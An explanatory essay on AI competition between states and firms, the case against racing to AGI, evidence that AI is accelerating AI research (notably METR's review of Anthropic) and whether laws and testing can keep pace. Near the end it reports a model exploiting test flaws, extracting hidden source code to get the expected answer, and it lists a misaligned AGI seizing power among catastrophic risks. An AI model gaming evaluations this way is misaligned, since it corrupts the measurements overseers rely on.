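A company that loses customers can still rely on the police and the courts, but a state has no higher authority to protect it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes rivalry between states to this insecurity. Because threats can appear unexpectedly and help may not come, governments guard their power relative to other countries, even if they don't want to dominate anyone. AI could affect both economic and military power, so a government that slowed AI development would have to worry about falling behind in both.

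Allan Dafoe, one of the political scientists who named structural risk, argues that military and economic competition can hold technology and society to a fairly fixed path, a general theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. How fixed the path looks depends mostly on the scale. On a small scale, inventors, officials and users plainly shape a technology, and events could have gone otherwise. Across many countries and several generations, their choices matter less, because the countries that adopted whatever made them richer or stronger came to dominate those that didn't. Someone can therefore steer a technology for years inside one country without affecting the long-run result.

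Medieval Europe had leagues of trading towns and independent cities as well as kingdoms. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) argues that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over the alternatives, partly because they rationalised their economies, for example with common weights and measures. This went along with a greater capacity to wage war. Territorial states took a long time to displace their rivals. The Hanseatic League, the best known of the town leagues, existed for several centuries alongside the kingdoms that replaced it, and held its last assembly in 1669.

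Competition may also affect how states treat their own people. *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes et al., 2024) examines how competitive pressure and technology together shape the internal structure of states. If the prevailing technology helps determine which kind of state competes best, a new technology could favor a different kind. Countries that educate their citizens and let them trade freely have done well in industrial competition, but they might have less of an advantage if AI did most of the work.

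However, the same pressure can have different effects on states. According to *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems*, international competition produces larger but looser empires where states are thinly spread, and larger, more centralised states where they are densely packed. The paper also casts doubt on the idea that foreign threats drive rulers to extract more from their subjects, since leaders try to maximise their resources anyway. So a government that cites a foreign rival as the reason for its AI programme might want much the same programme without that rival.

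### Does a country that slows down lose?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing, then argues against it. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that at least one rival is already racing to build it or probably will. It also assumes that a country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, and that each country's security depends on who gets that advantage.

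If all four are true, a country that slows down could lose its independence. This view has had influential supporters. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI, and the title of the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan included the words "Winning the Race".

People who favour racing also argue that a slowdown would delay safety work, because researchers can learn more about aligning powerful AI when they have it to study, and such systems might do some of the research themselves. This is a reasonable argument for building more capable models at some point, but a much weaker one for building the next model before anyone has had time to study the last.

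Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection is that the winner of a race would share in the harm. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad:

- a misaligned AGI takes power
- a person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate the world
- a country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI
- a series of smaller disruptions wears societies down until they collapse
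- people gradually hand over power, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Racing makes these risks more likely because it leaves less time for caution and for societies to adjust. The risks rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. A misaligned AGI would not benefit even the country that built it.

The danger of war is a particular problem for supporters of racing because their argument assumes that AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else. The more convinced a government is of this, the more reason it has to attack a rival that it sees is about to build AGI.

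Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others completely. If it couldn't, the countries behind it might catch up, and losing would be far less terrible. There would not even be a clear finish line, just as there is none in the competition for a larger economy. Their remaining point is that racing would make sense if a rival were certain to race, but no rival is certain to, and a government can influence what its rival does. A country that announces a race gives the other side a reason to join. At the time, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think that a race to AGI had begun. (What Washington and Beijing did in 2026 is a separate matter.)

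*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) addresses a narrower claim, made by many politicians and companies, that a country must drop its safety rules to stay ahead. In 2025, for example, members of the US Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country would lose to China without the ban, but it did not become law. Abiri accepts national security as the right test but argues that deregulation fails that test because its supporters rely on three bad assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation and that speed makes a country safer.

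The evidence on the first assumption is that the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that drops its safeguards loses them permanently and gains a lead of only a few months. But these figures are from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap can widen again. The two countries may also be further apart in how many chips they have to run their models on than in test scores.

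Fast copying weakens the selection argument. A country that can slow down for a year and then adopt what others have learned loses much less than it would if a lead grew by itself. But copying also means that one country's restraint will not keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and compares them to the environmental standards that preceded Tesla and BYD. Abiri also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. This finding is good evidence against the claim that all regulation is ruinous, but it is less informative about the rules that matter most for steering, since a rule requiring a developer to stop training a model would slow that developer down by design.

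Abiri responds to the third assumption by arguing that deregulation spreads the dangers it is meant to protect against, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. If a country removes its own safeguards, its enemies may end up using the resulting models. This seems right for models that others can download or steal, but it is less clear for a system that a government keeps secret.

### A handful of competitors and a few years

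Competitive selection can determine the path of AI only if there are enough competitors that reckless ones keep appearing, enough time for them to grow, and a real advantage in being reckless. Only a few companies train frontier models today. In biology, chance matters more in small populations, where a useful trait can disappear because the few animals that carry it happen to die. Similarly, among half a dozen companies, one gifted researcher or one expensive failed training run can determine which company leads, regardless of how careful each company is.

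If a cautious developer dropped out, a new company might replace it fairly soon. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years it was competing with the leaders. But an entrant now needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, so a few investors and suppliers could keep new companies out, which they couldn't do in an industry of thousands of small firms.

Within a few years, investors may weed out companies that refuse to compete, although that is too short a time for the slower selection that replaced the Hanseatic League. Developers buy the next generation of chips with money from investors who expect large profits, and a company that released nothing for a year could have trouble raising it. How soon this happens depends on how patient the company's investors are and how much other business it has. A company that sells only AI probably couldn't pay for a slow year, whereas Google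 can do so with its advertising revenue.

It is also hard to know whether recklessness is an advantage. Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, is willing to assume that selection shapes every social practice worth studying, but doubts that this helps to explain particular ones. A biologist can usually concentrate on a few pressures, such as finding food and avoiding predators. People adopt practices for a nearly unlimited number of reasons, many of which conflict, and researchers can rarely run an experiment to separate them. An AI developer has to please customers who want reliability, investors who want growth, researchers who may care about safety and governments that can fine it. If a careless company does well, it may have succeeded because of its carelessness or in spite of it.

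Anthropic's history shows how hard this is to judge. The company has presented itself as unusually cautious since its founders left OpenAI, and it is still one of the leading developers, so competition has not driven it out. But it did drop its promise to pause. Its leaders saw what might happen if they kept the promise and changed it beforehand. This account is more accurate than saying that selection removed the practice and left the company, because the leaders made a choice, and an agreement with rivals could have led them to a different one. With so few developers, most of the competitive pressure probably works through expectations like these.

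The selection argument applies better to businesses that will use AI than to frontier developers. Millions of businesses will be adopting AI for decades, and if automated management is cheaper and faster, those that refuse it will lose money every year. There are too many businesses for their chief executives to agree to hold back. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore continue even if the frontier developers agreed to slow down, although the AI involved would be less capable.

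States are few and seldom disappear, and conquests of entire countries have been rare since 1945. A country that fell behind in AI would normally lose income and influence long before it lost its independence, so it would have time to notice and change course. It would not have that time if a rival's lead became decisive within months, before anyone could copy it. This could only happen if AI greatly accelerated its own development.

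## Does AI progress feed on itself?

AI development could accelerate itself in two ways. In the research loop, better models do more of the research that produces better models. In the money loop, better models bring in revenue and investment, which developers spend on compute to train even better models.

People who say that AI progress feeds on itself may mean that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up compounds so that research keeps getting faster, or that nobody could interrupt the compounding once it began. These claims need separate evidence, because each can be true without the next. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown at a fairly steady rate of 1.5 times a year for six decades. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor can compound,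 but the operators can stop it by lowering the control rods.

### The money loop

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd adds up the revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a full year.

Much of the acceleration in AI companies' combined revenue comes from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of the total, rather than from a feedback loop gaining strength. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company has revenue of 100 that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth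 has sped up.

By the end of July 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to a source cited by Reuters. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in late September. Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Much of that money pays for data centres and chips.

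Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, estimate how much this spending contributes to progress. Over the past decade, investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year, and each dollar bought 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends multiplied effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by roughly ten a year. If investment had stayed flat, effective compute would have grown about 4.5-fold a year.

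Investors can also pay for compute long before customers do. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* had described the sale beforehand as possibly the biggest share offering ever. A listed company can raise more money by selling more shares, but its shareholders can sell theirs within minutes if growth slows.

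The size of the economy limits the money loop. If the four companies' capital spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year. So the growth has to slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy much larger. Investors might lose confidence well before that, and a crash would slow AI development even if no one had decided to slow it.

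Data centres also take a year or more to build, while better software can run on chips a developer already has. People who expect a sudden acceleration are therefore mostly thinking of the research loop.

### When does the research loop speed up?

Suppose that AI does all of a developer's research and the developer's compute stays fixed. Only software efficiency improves, meaning the amount of useful work the developer gets from the same chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more research.

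The balance between these effects depends on the returns to research, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, a developer that has done 100 units of research needs another 100 to double software efficiency, then 200 more to double it again, then 400. The workforce also doubles each time, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

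If r is 1.25, cumulative research has to grow 1.74-fold (2 to the power of 1/1.25) for each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling therefore needs 1.74 times as much new research as the one before, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes 1.74 ÷ 2, or 0.87, times as long. If r is 0.8, cumulative research has to grow 2.38-fold, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is below 1 whenever r is above 1.

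The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10 months | 3 months | 70 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 57 months | 295 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.25, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that, mathematically, an infinite number of doublings fit into 93 months. Nothing real grows to infinity. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth of this kind normally meets obstacles long before that and flattens into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where the obstacles to automated AI research lie.

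Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it would take about 60% as long. Better data may narrow this range, but it is hard to tell how much of past software progress came from additional research effort, because developers' compute for experiments was growing over the same years.

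### Experiments, judgement and training time

The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers make twice as much progress. But AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, and if the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the number of researchers halves the chips each has for experiments. They could partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully. If they couldn't, extra researchers would mostly add to the experiments waiting for chips.

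The formula also assumes that AI can do every part of the work. Suppose AI does 90% of a project ten times as fast as people do, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole project then goes only about five times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project could not go more than ten times as fast.

Judgement may be part of that remaining 10%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can check a program at once, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

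Research may also get harder more quickly than the formula assumes. A constant r already means that each doubling takes more work than the last, but r could fall as researchers use up the ideas in one approach. A new approach might raise it again.

The assumption of fixed compute errs in the other direction, because the money loop keeps adding chips. When r is below 1, for example 0.8, the research loop slows down if compute is fixed. But if compute grows at a steady rate, an r of 0.8 means that software efficiency eventually doubles four times for every doubling of compute. Progress would then be very fast, even though the research loop would not sustain an acceleration by itself.

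### How gains pass between rivals

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a whole development process, including the people in it, without assuming that AI does all the research. In this model, whether a small improvement in AI leads to a bigger or a smaller one later depends on a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic.

Suppose an improvement could make later research 4% more productive but also makes further progress 3% harder. Only half of the benefit reaches the next model, because staff have to review the AI's ideas and some fail. The reproduction number is then 4 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, so the effect fades from one generation of models to the next. If better procedures let 90% of the benefit through, the number rises to 1.2 and the effect grows. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so no particular level of intelligence marks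 the point where research becomes self-amplifying.

In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this number. A company can therefore progress quickly without any self-amplification. It can also pass the threshold unnoticed, because growth is slow at first when the number is just above 1. A benchmark chart alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

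The time it takes to develop a new model also limits the growth. Each development cycle multiplies the effect of an improvement by at most the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a cycle of six months, the effect would take almost two years to double, however many chips the company had. The reproduction number also falls as an approach nears its limits, so self-amplification may be strong for a while and then stop.

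Burtsev then adds other developers. Companies read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use some of the same tools, so an improvement at one company can speed up research at another. If two companies would each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Each company could then truthfully report that its own research loop was not self-amplifying, even though the industry's was.

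If one of these two companies stopped, the other's figure would fall back to 0.7. In a larger industry, one company's exit makes less difference. If ten companies each generate 0.5 internally and receive 0.07 from each of the others, their combined figure is 1.13. If one leaves, the figure is still 1.06. Slower sharing between all of them or slower use of AI's results inside each company could bring it below 1.

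All these figures are illustrative. Burtsev does not estimate the reproduction number for a real company, and existing tests do not measure how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. The network model still shows that measuring how much research each company has automated may miss a loop that runs through several companies.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a frontier developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. The work was equal to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic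 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR tracked Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. (The research group Epoch AI designed the original.) METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

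That interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, it got results from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. METR suggests Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

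Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. They would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Their conclusion also drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share would mean that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without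 AI's help.

In informal Slack polls, the employees gave a much higher estimate, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. These reports are more compatible with a twofold acceleration than they seem, because an experiment that takes an hour to program may still wait days for chips, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

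Figures for code need the same caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to argue that coding agents alone had still more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher could achieve. The argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

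In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

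Anthropic's results may not apply to other developers, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also reports that AI is doing more of the company's research work. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

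The claim that AI speeds up AI research is well supported, at least for Anthropic, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expressed much the same view in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Does the speed-up compound?

If a company doubles its pace once and then keeps to the new pace, its progress has sped up but is not compounding. Progress compounds only if AI keeps raising the pace, and a few months of data can hardly show whether it does. Three of the unreleased models in METR's data finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a one-off jump, but a lasting change could still be a single increase in the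 rate of progress.

METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration. It saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it warned of a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. However, it was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Even without a bottleneck, r could be above or below 1. In the example with r at 0.8, nothing blocks the research, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

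METR describes *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, as a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Like Burtsev, they derive a threshold of 1, but they derive it from how strongly each input to research responds to the others. They concluded that the loops were not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic, because a loop below the threshold can still make research faster than it would be without AI.

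In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI is as close to automating research as the popular forecasts suggest. Many of these forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Naam argues that the tests behind this measure favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that work inside companies is much messier. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

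Naam's criticism is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon do years of research alone. It is a weaker objection to METR's findings about Anthropic, where most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people. An agent that fails half of its four-hour tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, because the company has published less detail than OpenAI.

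Other researchers think the compounding could begin soon. A paper by 22 authors, published on 28 September 2026, warned about the pace of automated AI research. According to Exame, it said some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report then led many forecasters to expect faster progress. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

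Some forecasters had to revise their views considerably. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude, the company's model, could be leading most of its research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

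There are reasons to be cautious about these new forecasts. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. AI may also have taken over the easiest tasks first, in which case it will take over the rest more slowly. And much of the reaction came from people who already expected fast progress. Still, it makes sense for forecasters who had expected little acceleration to raise their probability of compounding when they learn that acceleration is already under way, even if nobody has yet observed compounding.

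### Could anyone interrupt it?

If the research loop begins to compound, a developer could still stop its own loop immediately, whatever the value of r, by cutting off the chips or electricity its AI researchers need. The overall process would be harder to stop if other companies carried on or someone had copied the models.

People also still do essential parts of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and OpenAI says that humans are still central to its research. In Burtsev's model, when a company is slow to review AI's work, fewer of the gains carry over to its next AI system. These reviews also give staff a chance to stop something dangerous, so a company that automates them to save time strengthens the feedback loop and loses some of its chances to interrupt it.

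Developers are choosing how far to automate AI research. OpenAI says its reporting on research acceleration should not be taken as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. But it aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. A company could keep people in charge of such a system, although it would risk falling behind if it waited for their approval and a rival did not.

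Compounding would mainly reduce the time available to react. Suppose a government needs 12 months to agree on a response and carry it out. In the example with r at 1.25, software efficiency doubles once in those 12 months if the government starts at the beginning, but more than four times if it starts after nine doublings. With r at 0.8, efficiency would grow by less than a quarter of a doubling in the 12 months after nine doublings, so a government that started late would have more time to respond than one that started early.

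## Can laws, testing and public debate keep up with the pace?

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the argument from speed more fully in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They compare the time people need to make meaningful choices to a driver's reaction time. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 40 metres before braking, and better brakes don't shorten that distance.

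Grace, Young and Hart argue that advanced AI may bring rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. The faster things change, the harder it is for people to notice a problem while it is small, or to prepare for one before it arises. At some pace, human choices would have a negligible effect on events. They also argue that a future nobody is choosing would probably be bad for people. That conclusion is open to doubt, and they themselves list the objection that deliberate steering may not play a large part in whether civilisations survive. But the claim that no one can steer doesn't depend on it.

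"Speed" can mean several things here. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, developers may release new systems faster than earlier inventors did, AI may speed up the invention of other technologies such as weapons, and society may change faster as a result. Slow institutions can cope with some of these changes. For example, a rule that took years to write can govern a trading program that acts in milliseconds, as long as the rule still fits next year's programs. How quickly more capable systems arrive matters more for laws and tests than how quickly each system acts.

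### Two clocks

If a capability doubles every D months and an institution takes R months to notice a change, decide what to do and act, the capability will have grown by a factor of 2^(R/D) by the time the institution has acted.

Suppose a regulator needs 24 months to make a rule. If the capability the rule covers doubles every four months, it doubles six times and grows 64-fold. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times and grows 11-fold. In either case, the regulator has written its rule for a much weaker system than the one it has to regulate.

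Cutting the cycle to 12 months would reduce the 64-fold growth to 8-fold, and so would slowing progress to one doubling every eight months. By this arithmetic, faster institutions and slower development can therefore have the same effect.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The four-month and seven-month figures come from METR's work on time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method:

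1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed is the length of the task.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

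So the horizon measures how difficult a task is and doesn't directly measure how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

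*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models on a broader mix of questions, without letting them write out any reasoning before answering, and found a doubling time of 373 days.

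| What the researchers measured | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Models answering without written reasoning | 373 days | 4-fold |
| METR's tasks, since 2019 | 7 months | 11-fold |
| METR's tasks, possible pace in 2024 | 4 months | 64-fold |
| METR's tasks, since 2024, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | about 290-fold |

The choice of period and task matters a great deal, but errors in timing the human experts seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time, which is all the comparison of clocks uses, moved by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have biased the results by giving harder tasks to stronger people, and the public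 data were not enough to test for this.

### Why a longer horizon does not mean equally more danger

A 64-fold increase in a capability on METR's scale does not make it 64 times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, estimates how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI separately from how long it takes people. Difficulty need not rise in step with time, so going from one hour to two may be a bigger or smaller step than going from eight to sixteen. Danger also tends to increase in jumps. A model might still be unable to break into a well-defended network after several doublings, then become able to after the next.

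Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate shows little about reliability, and that success at software tasks is not general intelligence. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks rarely involve other agents or penalties for mistakes, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to treat METR's time horizon as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers, but they are less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker whose model fails half the time can often try again.

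Social effects also depend on how many people use AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites census figures showing that AI use among American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. At that rate, the share would double in about 20 months, and some economists expect full adoption to take decades. So institutions have more time to deal with harms that depend on wide use, such as lost jobs, than with harms that one copy of a model could cause.

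### Where the clocks have already crossed

Testers have begun to run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR's method works only if a model fails at some tasks, but most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its results were already imprecise by then. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. With a four-month doubling time, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

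Longer tasks are slow to build because METR can time a month-long task properly only by paying someone to spend a month doing it. In November 2026 it published results from a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than any in the old one, according to Newsroom America. METR still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure in the full title of its announcement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

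Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. People have to check suspicious runs, which takes time.

Other hard tests have also quickly stopped being useful. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. The best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared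 the tier exhausted 14 months later, according to QbitAI. If a law's requirements depend on a model's test score, the test must still be informative when the law is in force.

A single round of testing can still be finished before a model is released. METR's tests take at least one or two weeks, and METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September. But a short test can answer only narrow questions. METR's deeper review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, long enough for the company to finish training new models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, worries that if each model arrives sooner than the last, there will be less and less time to check one before it helps to build the next.

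Public debate starts later still, because it is mostly about models that companies have already released. Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that the public couldn't use.

Many large companies say little publicly about the risks of AI. Saeri and colleagues searched documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and estimated that 62% of the top thousand did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Almost none mentioned competition at the expense of safety, although experts had ranked it among the most severe risks. A company can manage a risk without writing about it, but investors and regulators can't tell from outside whether it does.

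Legislation has been slowest. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators added such rules before agreeing on a text in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers' duties for new general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. With a seven-month doubling time, that period contains nine doublings, or roughly a 500-fold increase. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

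Some of this delay was deliberate, to give companies time to comply. Developers could start preparing well before anyone could fine them, so the Act had some effect before August 2026. Still, a new law of this kind could stop a dangerous model only if work on the law began years before the model existed.

### If progress is slower than it looks

One reply on AI Impacts' list is that rapid change is not certain. Doubling times can lengthen, and Ramez Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest that progress is slower on real work than on neatly defined tests. It is also unclear whether AI will accelerate its own development.

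How much this helps depends on the institution. Even at the 373-day doubling time from *Think Fast*, a capability would have doubled five times between the Commission's proposal and the start of its enforcement powers. A legislature that takes five years is too slow for any of the published rates. The difference matters for a regulator that could act within a year, because the capability would double about once in that year at the slowest rate and four times at the fastest.

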